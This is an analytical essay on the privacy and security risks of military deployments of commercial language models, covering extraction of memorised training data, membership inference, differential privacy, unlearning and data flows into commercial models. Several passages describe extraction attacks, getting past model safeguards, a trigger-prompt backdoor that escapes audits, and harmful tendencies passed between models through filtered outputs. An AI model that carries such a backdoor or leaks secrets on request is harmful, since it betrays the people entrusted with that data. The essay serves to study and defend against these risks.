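The case for separation is strong for some tasks. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that models built for one military purpose can be more effective at it than general ones. A model that only recognises missile launchers in radar images doesn't need to write code or draft memos, so an agency could train it on its own images with far less computing than a general model needs, and would lose little by not starting from a commercial model. The case is much weaker for GenAI.mil, where more than a million people want help with ordinary office work and the best general model is usually a commercial one.

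### Grok and the demand for testing first

A government can refuse particular commercial models without giving them all up. xAI's Grok is one disputed case. On 15 March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Pete Hegseth about the Pentagon's reported decision to let xAI into classified systems despite concerns at the National Security Agency and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing. She asked what safeguards, in the department's agreement with xAI or elsewhere in the department, would keep Grok from leaking sensitive or classified military information. She also asked about defences against data poisoning, what the department had done about the two agencies' concerns, and whether it had put Grok through its usual testing and evaluation.

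Warren had raised concerns about leakage before. In May 2025 she asked how the department would keep companies from illegally training commercial models on government data, according to The Star's *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting* (2025). In a letter that September, she wrote that she saw no indication that xAI's contract limited Elon Musk's ability to collect and use national security data (Office of Senator Warren, 2025).

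The 2026 letter takes its account of the agency reviews from the press, mainly The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). A classified NSA review of several language models in November 2024 found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude. Those concerns deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. A GSA team found that Grok had a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance" when it ran without added safeguards. Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office had also declined to pursue Grok, partly because the sources of its training data were hard to track and xAI had done too little adversarial testing. The GSA responded that it had followed established procedures.

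These concerns only partly involve leaks. The NSA's findings are secret, so the public can't tell whether they involved leakage. A model that complies too readily could be easier to persuade to reveal what is in its context, but the GSA's published wording is about unsafe behaviour in general. The letter's clearest evidence of a leak is that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations appeared in Google's search results in 2025. That was a failure of the public service and does not show that the model leaks information. Most of the newspaper's account comes from unnamed sources.

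The Pentagon does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Its spokesman Sean Parnell had told The Wall Street Journal in February that the department was "excited to have xAI" and looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil. On 6 July Warren (2026) wrote again about all eight companies with agreements for classified networks. She complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts except that they allowed any "lawful operational use", and asked how it compared the accuracy of different suppliers' models. Eight weeks later Grok went live on GenAI.mil. Its Impact Level 5 approval covers only the hosting environment, not what the NSA found in the model.

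Testing first is easier to defend than full separation. It doesn't require a government to build anything, and evidence against one supplier need not count against the rest. But test results go out of date quickly. xAI has released several new versions of Grok since the NSA's review, and they may be better or worse. Each version would need new tests, and Khlaaf said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts allowed. She also said that the department had halved its operational testing office. Under the same contracts, the companies were due to forecast the risks of their own products, which Khlaaf told The Intercept was a conflict of interest.

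The June memorandum tightens the schedule further. It orders agencies to deploy new models within a month and calls for reliable and controllable systems, but it names no office to check them and directs no money to the work, according to War on the Rocks. Requiring companies to pass a test first would mean little unless the testers could delay deployment past that deadline.

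## What can be recovered from a trained model

What a model has memorised from classified documents doesn't matter if everyone who uses it may read all of them. If users have different access rights, as could happen under the Pentagon's March 2026 plan, the agency needs evidence that the model will not reveal secrets to people with no right to them. Training the model to refuse forbidden questions is not enough, because the secrets stay in the weights. No such evidence is public for classified text, but researchers have run many tests with books, emails, medical records and planted secrets, and have recovered anywhere from none to nearly all of the material.

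### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a passage if its weights hold information about that passage beyond general knowledge of the language or subject. A model that can state the value of 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the answer or may have learned to multiply. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates memorisation from general learning by measuring compression. When a language model gives a passage a higher probability, it can encode the passage in fewer bits. If a trained model needs fewer bits for a passage than a strong general model does, the difference is the amount memorised.

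Extraction means getting training text back out of the model. In the standard test, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Extracting books from production language models*, a researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text and gives the model the first 50. The extraction succeeds if the model continues with exactly the other 50. For secrets that testers have planted in the training data, a finer measure is exposure, which Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, define as

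exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

Suppose the secret is a random six-digit code, and testers rank all one million possible codes by how probable the model makes them. If the true code comes first, its exposure is about 20 bits, the maximum. If it comes halfway down the list, its exposure is 1 bit, and an attacker learns almost nothing.

Membership inference means telling whether a particular document was in a model's training data. Researchers usually score it by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training document above a random one from outside the training set. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. This leak can matter even if the model reproduces none of the document's text. For example, an official who has seen an unconfirmed report of an operation might learn that it is genuine by finding that the agency's model was trained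 on it.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that they could recover passages of training data word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In a 2023 paper, they found that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data and the length of the prompt. The same year, Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT, even though chat models rarely reproduce their training data in ordinary use.

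### How much the weights can hold

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights, some of them on random strings. Random strings contain no general patterns to learn, so any compression has to come from memorisation. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that published estimates range from 2 to 4 bits.

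At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times its capacity, so it can't store most of that text word for word. But an agency would probably fine-tune on far less. Ten thousand reports of 5,000 characters each would take up 50 megabytes, about one-seventieth of the model's capacity. The capacity estimate is an upper limit and does not show how much of the reports the model would memorise.

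A small adapter can store a large amount of sensitive information. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found that adapters on a small base model store 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight. One of their smallest adapters for a 1.5-billion-weight model had 1.15 million weights and stored about 2 bits in each, for a total of nearly 290 kilobytes, which is enough for a list of more than 10,000 names.

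How much secret information a model stores also depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model directly on the correct answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers that it generates itself. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the answers and trained the same adapter both ways. With supervised fine-tuning, the adapter stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent of that in eight-digit ones. With reinforcement learning, it stored none, because the model almost never produced a secret by chance and so never received a reward for it. An agency might therefore use reinforcement learning to teach a skill with less risk to its secrets, but it could not teach the model classified facts that way.

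### Books and email addresses

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial models. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their best runs recovered 95.8 per cent of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. The settings differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. They recovered no more than 10 per cent of most of the books they tried.

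A famous novel is an extreme case, because a web-scale training set probably contains many copies and quotations of it, whereas an agent's name might appear in only three cables. The experiment is still relevant to government versions of these products, because it shows that safeguards on a finished model may not stop extraction. Safeguards can also hide memorised text without removing it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT brought out pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. An agency that fine-tunes a model for a new task might expose secrets from earlier training in the same way, even if the new data are harmless.

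Contact details are closer to the kind of fact an agency wants to protect. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) chose 500 documents, each containing a real email address or telephone number, from the public training data of Pythia, a family of open models. When given the text just before the address or number, the largest model tested (6.9 billion weights) reproduced the contact detail exactly for 83 documents, or 16.6 per cent. Maricato counted a leak only if the model did not also produce the same detail after unrelated text, which ruled out common ones it might output anywhere.

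The leak rate was 35.8 per cent when the surrounding text was computer code or similar material, and 12.1 per cent in ordinary prose. It also rose steadily with model size, from 5.6 per cent in a model with 410 million weights. The best commercial models are probably far larger than any of those tested, although their developers also take more care to stop them reciting training data. Maricato found no measurable benefit from removing duplicates from the training data.

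### Detecting a document in the training data

Membership inference works poorly against models trained on a single pass through a huge amount of text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to 1 billion weights to test one of the strongest known attacks. The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, and larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. But the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the researchers trained a model on two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it.

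Fine-tuning usually repeats a small data set several times, and the attacks work much better on that data. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model with 1 billion weights on several data sets. Without special protection, their strongest attack averaged an AUC of 0.98 on text unlike the original training data and 1.00 on text like it. That attack used a comparison model trained on similar private data, which few outsiders would have. But an attack that used only the public base model for comparison still averaged 0.88 on the unfamiliar text. This supports Khlaaf and colleagues' worry that a public relative of a government model helps an adversary, at least if the adversary can also see the government model's output probabilities.

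Some published results on membership inference are misleading because the training documents in the test can be identified without querying the model. On one popular benchmark, the training documents are older than the rest, and Maricato's simple program scored 0.97 using only the words in the documents.

A good score on a membership inference test doesn't show which secrets an attacker could extract. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the risks of membership inference and extraction, and *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reducing one need not reduce the other. Failed membership inference attacks therefore don't show that an agency's secrets are safe.

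### Secrets in fine-tuning data

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the military case. The researchers fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 2 billion weights on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and telephone numbers, each of which appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave the models the text that came before each of these planted secrets and checked whether the secret appeared in the answer.

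The models revealed far more of the secrets that were repeated often in their training data. Google's Gemma-2-2B revealed 46.9 per cent of the secrets that appeared five times and 88.1 per cent of those that appeared ten times. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B revealed 16.4 per cent at five copies, 64.4 per cent at ten and 94.7 per cent at twenty. Gemma-3-1B revealed almost none at up to ten copies, but 61.7 per cent at fifty. To check whether the difference arose because some secrets were easier to memorise, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2 on the same 50 secrets at several frequencies. It revealed none after one copy and nearly all after fifty.

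These results are worrying for an intelligence agency because an important source or operation is likely to appear in many reports. In a model trained on those reports, the secrets the agency rarely wrote about would be safest. Even those could leak, since the 2021 work on GPT-2 found that a model can memorise text that appears only once in its training data.

The evidence from hospital records is less clear. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write plans for further treatment. The patients' names appeared only in the input and were irrelevant to the task. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the model revealed it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised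 them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger.

The task probably explains much of the difference, because Noor and colleagues trained their models to output the secrets, while the hospital models never had to output a name. An agency could reduce the risk by choosing tasks whose answers contain no secrets. But if it trains a model to predict every word of whole intelligence reports, it trains the model to output the secrets in them too.

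Recovery also depends on how easy a secret is to guess. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on medical and legal conversations to which they had added invented personal details. For the medical data, an attacker who knew only a person's name and could make 50 guesses found the right city in 15.7 per cent of cases and the right email address in 15.9 per cent. The attacker found the right date of birth in only 0.2 per cent, probably because a name gives no clue to it.

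An attacker who had a redacted copy of the person's record did better, finding 23.5 per cent of cities and 2.5 per cent of birth dates. An official may well have such a copy, since agencies often circulate reports with the source's details removed. The attacker could have guessed some of these details without any leak, but in nearly every setting the fine-tuned model revealed more than the original one. The attack needed the model's word probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

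Training only an adapter may reduce leakage. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that models trained this way copy almost none of their fine-tuning data verbatim, and much less than fully fine-tuned models do. But Noor and colleagues also trained only adapters, so this method does not protect a secret that appears often in the training data.

The effect of model size on memorisation of fine-tuning data is less certain. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models memorise considerably more when fine-tuning changes their weights. But in the hospital experiments, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of names revealed by models with 8 to 12 billion weights.

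### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, limits the effect of any one record on the model. Let M be the training method, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record. The method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The term δ is a very small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Before adding the noise, developers usually cap how much each example can affect each update to the weights.

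Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, derive what this means for an attacker. Suppose he could guess a secret with probability κ without the model. If δ is zero and one record contains the secret, his chance after questioning the model is at most

e^ε · κ

This holds however many questions he asks, as long as κ allows for the number of final guesses he may make.

For example, a model might be trained with differential privacy at ε = 2 on data that includes one report naming the port where a source works. If there are 1,000 plausible ports, a blind guess succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. Access to the model can multiply this by at most e², or about 7.4, which raises it to 0.74 per cent. If five reports name the port, the exponent becomes 5 × 2, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Multiplying 0.1 per cent by 22,000 gives 2,200 per cent, so the guarantee no longer limits how often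 a guess can succeed.

A random ten-letter password would still be safe in the same five reports. It has about 140 trillion possible values, and even 22,000 times a blind guess is a negligible chance. In general, if k records contain a secret with N equally likely values and the attacker gets one guess, keeping his chance below τ requires

N ≥ e^(kε) / τ

To keep the risk to one in 1,000 at ε = 2, the secret needs about 7,400 possible values if it appears in one record and 22 million if it appears in five. Passwords and encryption keys easily meet this requirement, but the date of an operation doesn't, nor does the name of a source known to be one of 300 people in a ministry.

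The agency could treat all the reports on one source as a single record, which would restore the stronger guarantee. But it would have to find every report that mentions the source, even indirectly, and add more noise to keep the same ε.

### The cost of the guarantee

Google's VaultGemma is the main demonstration that a developer can train a whole language model with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025, *VaultGemma*) trained its 1 billion weights from scratch with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in 10 billion. They tested about a million samples of the training text and found no passages that the model had memorised, exactly or approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

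The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, a page or two of text, and counts repeated sequences separately. Some documents could appear up to seven times, in which case the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. A long intelligence report would also fill several sequences, each of which might mention the same secret.

VaultGemma's developers say it is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. It scored 11.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge, against 39.8 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports an average score for factual accuracy on scientific topics of 39.5 per cent for VaultGemma, against 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods, but a military that wants the best available model would still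 give up a lot of performance by choosing VaultGemma.

An agency could apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, this stopped every leak they tested for. With ε = 5, they recovered none of the planted secrets in 9,600 attempts, even those that appeared 50 times. For a secret that appears 50 times, the guarantee's factor is e²⁵⁰, which is too large to rule out a leak. So differential privacy can protect much better in practice than its guarantee suggests, at least against the attacks that researchers try.

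The noise made the models worse. The table compares the accuracy of models after ordinary and private fine-tuning on a language test with three possible answers, where guessing scores about 33 per cent.

| Model | Copies at which ordinary fine-tuning revealed at least half the secrets | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
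| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | more than 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The largest of the four lost the least, but four small models are too few to establish a trend. The protection from VaultGemma's private training did not extend to new data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model revealed 45.8 per cent of the secrets that appeared 50 times. Capping each example's effect without adding noise barely reduced accuracy, but it did not reliably prevent leaks. It delayed leaks from Llama, but the model still revealed every secret that appeared 50 times. Gemma-3 revealed more of the secrets that appeared 50 times than it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

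### Removing a secret from the weights

An agency might find that it has trained a shared model on a document from the wrong compartment. When classified data ends up on a system that isn't approved for it, the government calls this a spill and has a procedure for handling it. Staff isolate the system, identify the information involved, trace where else it has gone, and erase it.

Isolating a model is easy because the agency can stop running it. Tracing the information is harder because staff have to find every saved version of the weights, every model fine-tuned from them, and any model trained on these models' answers. Erasing the information is hardest because the weights don't store it in a separate file that staff could delete.

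Deleting every copy of the model removes the secret along with everything else the model learned. The agency can then go back to a version from before the mistake and train again without the document. The new weights will not depend on the document, so no attack can recover the secret from them unless other training documents also contain it. Retraining takes little work if the document went into a single adapter. If it went into a large model that many offices use, those offices may have to wait weeks for a replacement.

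Unlearning is an alternative that takes less computation. The developer trains the finished model a little more to make the unwanted material less likely to appear in its answers. Szep and colleagues found that this reduced leaks of names with less harm to performance than some other methods. But they tested different names from the ones they used for unlearning, so the method seems to have made the model less likely to output names in general. That could be useful in a hospital, but it does not show that the model no longer contains a particular name.

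Other recent studies suggest that the information often stays in the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) tested unlearned models on three benchmarks and found that their internal activity still carried the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. Someone who steals the weights can see this activity, though a chat user can't. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered forgotten knowledge by changing only the wording of the question. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews earlier work in which translating or rephrasing a question had the same effect.

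Forgotten material can also return when someone trains the model again. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with three common unlearning methods quickly regained it. The paper's own method resisted better, but not as well as retraining the model without the data. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that did very well on standard tests of forgetting, but retraining the model on the forgotten data weakened its effect too.

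Those two experiments test a harsher case than an agency faces, because an attacker who already has the forgotten text doesn't need to recover it. Che and colleagues cite more worrying results, in which a small amount of training on loosely related public text made models reproduce forgotten passages word for word. An agency could cause this itself by updating a model with new documents about the same region.

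The studies use different methods and tests, so they don't give a single rate at which unlearned facts return. Some newer methods are more durable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the weakness of most methods to changing only the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, which further training easily restores. Changing the minor patterns as well significantly reduced how much knowledge came back. A spill procedure requires erasure, though, so a reduction is not enough.

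For now, unlearning is best used as a temporary measure while the agency prepares a clean replacement. Until then, the agency can restrict the model to people who are allowed to read the document. If outsiders already have copies of the weights, the agency has to treat the secret as compromised.

### A test for a given model

Results from small open models can't show what a particular military model would reveal. The agency could find out by planting invented secrets in the training data and trying to recover them, as Noor and colleagues did.

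The planted secrets should look like real ones, such as an agent's name or a base's location, and should appear in realistic reports with the same range of frequencies as real secrets. Their exact values must be hard to guess. Che and colleagues show that recovering an easily guessed secret does not prove that the model leaked more than its privacy guarantee allows. The agency should also prepare similar secrets and leave them out of training, to measure how often testers guess a secret by luck.

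The agency would then train the model exactly as it plans to for real use. The testers should have whatever an unauthorised official might have, including redacted reports, the public version of the model and plenty of time. If the agency is worried about theft, some testers should also have the weights. They should repeat the test after any unlearning and after each later round of fine-tuning, since both can change what they can extract.

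The result should be a count of the secrets recovered at each frequency, rather than average scores for membership inference. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, such scores were only slightly to moderately better than chance at predicting which secrets would be recovered.

The more secrets testers plant, the stronger the evidence of a low leak rate if they recover none. If they recover none of 3,000, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the true leak rate is below about one in 1,000, provided the planted secrets are independent of one another and typical of the real ones. At that rate, a model trained on 50,000 real secrets could still leak up to 50 of them.

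The test also can't detect deliberate sabotage. Che and colleagues built models that reproduced a hidden text word for word when given a special prompt, and the usual audits didn't reveal it. Someone who controlled the training could do the same with a real secret, and testers who didn't know the prompt would probably miss it.

If testers recover even one planted secret that they couldn't have guessed, the agency should not share the model across compartments. If they recover none, the agency knows only that the attacks they tried failed on that version of the model. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the base model or someone published a better attack.

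## What passes between government use and commercial models

Members of the public can extract a government secret from a model's weights only if they can query that model. Mehta's view that outward leaks are the smaller risk therefore depends on how much of the information officials enter ends up in the models companies sell outside government.

Suppose an analyst at a military logistics command writes an estimate of how long the fuel at a Gulf port would last in a war. The estimate is controlled unclassified information, so she may use it on GenAI.mil. She uploads it to ChatGPT Mil and asks for a summary. The estimate could then reach a commercial model by several routes, and different rules are meant to block each one.

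### Prompts, feedback and logs

The most direct route would be for a company to copy a government user's conversation into the training data for its next public model. OpenAI and Google have both ruled this out for GenAI.mil. OpenAI's promise covers its "public or commercial models", while Google Cloud (2025) promises that the data is "never used to train Google's public models". Google's wording does not make clear whether a model sold only to businesses counts as public, or whether Google may use the data to test a model. Google may well intend no such exceptions, but only the contract can confirm that. The service also runs in a separate government environment, so a person or program would have to export the conversation before it could be used for training.

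Federal policy partly backs these promises. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) tells agencies to "permanently prohibit" companies from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. The ban covers what officials enter and what the model produces, so it would protect the analyst's estimate and the summary. Vendors should also collect and keep agency data only when the contract reasonably requires it.

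But the policy exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI bought as part of a national security system, a legal category that includes classified networks. Other rules therefore have to prevent leaks where they would do the most damage. It is less clear whether GenAI.mil is exempt, because the category generally excludes routine administration but includes systems that directly support military missions. The policy also applies only to contracts whose solicitations were issued from about 30 September 2025, and to older contracts renewed after that. Because it binds agencies, a company has to obey the ban only if the agency has written it into the contract.

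The GSA has gone further with a standard contract clause. The March 2026 draft barred companies from using government data to train or improve a model, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. It also required them to keep the data separate from commercial customers' data, delete it when the contract ended and certify the deletion in writing. The June draft also barred training and fine-tuning on government data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes in the final version and does not mention that ban being weakened or dropped. The clause took effect on 19 October and overrides conflicting commercial terms, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

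But the clause applies to the GSA's own contracts. The GSA's discount deal for ChatGPT, announced in September, incorporates the agency's AI terms, but the Pentagon negotiated its 2025 agreements with the AI companies separately. The clause would protect the analyst's estimate only if the Pentagon adopted similar terms.

Sensitive information can leak through user feedback, which is easy to overlook. Companies use ratings of answers to train their models. If the analyst marks her summary as wrong and adds that the port holds nineteen days of fuel, not ninety, her comment contains the secret. A typed correction is clearly data that an official has entered, so the ban in M-25-22 should cover it. A bare thumbs-down is harder to classify, because it reveals almost nothing by itself but is useful for training only together with the conversation it refers to. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*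 (2026) reports that the GSA's March draft explicitly covered user feedback.

Logs can be revealing even when they contain none of the document's text. If a command that rarely asks about a certain port sends 300 questions about it in one night, the number alone suggests that something is about to happen. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), counted logs and metadata among the outputs it protected. The final clause excludes "technical system-level generated information" from its definition of outputs, but adds a category called Government Usage Context. This covers records that exist because the government used the model and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. Records can meet this test alone or in combination, so the logs of those 300 questions probably would. But the company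 holds the logs and will usually be the first to judge whether they meet the test.

### Test sets and briefings

The Pentagon can also give the companies information deliberately. In July 2025 its chief digital and AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). All four contracts contain a provision on information sharing, which The Intercept published in September 2026. The companies may receive "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", briefings on operational missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. One stated purpose of the briefings is to "inform development / release of technologies". In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and likely future uses, and their engineers and policy experts join it in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.

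Companies need this exchange because they can't make a model useful for military logistics without knowing what logistics officers ask. But the exchange happens outside GenAI.mil, and the promises about that platform cover only data that passes through it. Those promises would not apply if the Pentagon turned the analyst's estimate into twenty test questions and sent them to a company under its 2025 contract.

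How much then reaches a commercial model depends on what the company does with the questions. If it trains on them, the model may memorise the answers. If it uses them only to choose the best of several finished versions, very little gets through. Choosing among k versions can convey at most

log₂ k

bits of information about the test, which is 4 bits for sixteen versions and far too little to hold the estimate. Companies often do something in between, though. Engineers read the questions the model got wrong and write similar ones for the next round of training. Their examples might teach only how to read a fuel table, or they might repeat the name of the port and a figure close to the real one.

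The Intercept doesn't report any clause in these contracts that restricts training on the shared material or reusing it in commercial products. Such a clause may exist, because the government blacked out many passages, including the descriptions of deliverables that it added later. The contracts use the phrase "frontier AI models" for what the exchange will refine, which could mean a military copy or the commercial product. If the test questions are classified, the ordinary rules still bar the company from putting them on an unapproved computer. The gap in protection is larger for sensitive material that isn't classified, such as the analyst's estimate.

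Standard procurement rules may not fill that gap. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists OpenAI's award as an "other transaction" agreement from June 2025. Congress created this type of agreement to let agencies buy research and prototypes outside most of the usual purchasing rules, which leaves the parties to negotiate their own data terms. The award also came before the start date in M-25-22. The award's end date has since moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and if that counts as a renewal, M-25-22 might now apply to any part of the work outside national security systems.

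OpenAI has published parts of its February 2026 agreement for classified networks. The published parts cover surveillance, weapons and lawful use, but not training on the government's data or reusing it. The rules on classified information apply regardless of what the contract omits, but OpenAI has made a clearer public promise about the unclassified platform than about the classified one.

### What engineers bring back

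Engineers with clearances, such as those OpenAI places with military commands, can carry information back to their employer without copying a file. OpenAI also expects its safety and alignment researchers to "help improve systems over time". It plans to join a Pentagon working group of AI companies, cloud providers and the department's policy and operational staff.

Anyone who passes on classified information without authorisation risks prosecution. This strongly deters deliberate disclosure, but it gives engineers less guidance on how they may use general lessons from classified work. Suppose an engineer sees the model misread the fuel tables in a secret report, then returns to the company and writes a hundred invented fuel tables to train the next commercial model. If the tables are truly invented, he has passed on only the fact that military models struggle with fuel tables, and a ban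 on using that fact would defeat much of the purpose of his visit. If he bases them on what he remembers, he may also pass on real quantities. Only a reviewer who has seen the secret report could tell the difference, and the public record of these contracts doesn't mention such a review.

OpenAI's safety classifiers raise a similar problem. The best examples for improving them would be the classified conversations they screen, but a classifier trained on those conversations should stay on the classified network, like any other model trained on secrets. The published terms don't address this.

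The GSA's final clause lets providers of hosting, technical support, security and maintenance see government data, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. It covers subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia supported this limit, arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The limit is sensible as long as someone tracks where the data goes.

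### Tuned weights and their outputs

An agency might fine-tune a model on the analyst's estimate and thousands of similar documents. If the company then built its next commercial product on the tuned weights, that product would retain whatever the model had memorised. For a model tuned on classified data, the marking rule and the sealed network should both prevent this. For unclassified work, the barrier is mainly contractual. Fox Rothschild (2026) reports that under the GSA's March draft, a company needed written authorisation to reuse custom developments in a commercial version. According to PilieroMazza, the June draft gave the government ownership of those developments.

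Companies can also transfer knowledge by training one model on another's answers, without copying any weights. Developers do this routinely because a strong model can produce good training examples cheaply. If the tuned model writes that the port holds nineteen days of fuel and a company trains on that answer, the new model may learn the figure. The ban in M-25-22 covers this case because it includes outputs. A reviewer who read the answers could also remove the figure.

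Some information can pass through outputs that look harmless to any reviewer. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. In another experiment, a tendency to give harmful answers passed through filtered numbers. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

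A simplified version of their proof explains why the shared base matters. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the first model (the teacher) its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs on the training text respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from those of the unchanged copy (the student) by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

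η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. To find how far this takes the student in the teacher's direction, one multiplies it by Δ, which gives η‖JΔ‖². This can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the text is about. With different base models, J and the starting weights differ, and the argument fails.

A government model and its commercial parent share a base, so they meet the condition. But the text experiments were about preferences and tendencies, which affect answers to many questions and take little information to specify. Cloud and colleagues did not test whether a particular fact, such as a name or a quantity of fuel, can pass through text on other subjects. The formula suggests this would be difficult. The student receives only the part of Δ that changes the teacher's outputs on the training text, and memorising one fuel figure probably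 changes very little of what a model writes about anything else.

The effect isn't limited to likes and dislikes. In an experiment with small image models, a student model learned to recognise handwritten digits with more than 50 per cent accuracy after training only on a teacher model's responses to random noise. But the student had the teacher's raw numerical outputs, which carry much more information than text. Until someone tests whether facts can also pass between models this way, an agency would be wise to restrict all output from a model trained on secrets, even when reviewers find nothing sensitive in it.

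### Officials who use public chatbots

The analyst could bypass all these barriers by pasting her estimate into the public version of ChatGPT. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps the rest of the civilian government protect its networks, had put contracting documents into public ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only".

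According to ClearanceJobs, he had asked for permission to use ChatGPT. Most employees of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, could not use it and had an internal chatbot called DHSChat instead. The department configures most of its AI tools to keep documents from leaving federal networks. CISA's security controls flagged the uploads, and the agency held an internal review. Ensar Seker, chief information security officer at the threat intelligence firm SOCRadar, told ClearanceJobs that what stood out was "an exception granted", not a lack of tools or awareness. The exception removed the barrier that would have stopped the uploads, leaving only the controls that flagged them.

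Ross Coffman, a retired general who heads a technology company, overstated the risk when he told ClearanceJobs that information placed in a commercial model "becomes accessible to all". For that to happen, OpenAI would have to keep the documents and train on them, the model would have to memorise them, and somebody would have to extract them. No public evidence shows that any of this happened. Seker raised the better-founded concern that once an official has uploaded a document to a public service, nobody can fully verify whether the company keeps it, reuses it or exposes it later.

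Procurement rules offer little protection when an official opens a public chatbot, because the rules work through contracts and the official normally uses the chatbot on the terms the company offers everyone. The agency has to rely on blocking the site, monitoring uploads and providing a tool good enough that staff don't look elsewhere. Only the last of these affects what staff do on a personal computer at home.

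### Sensitive records already on the web

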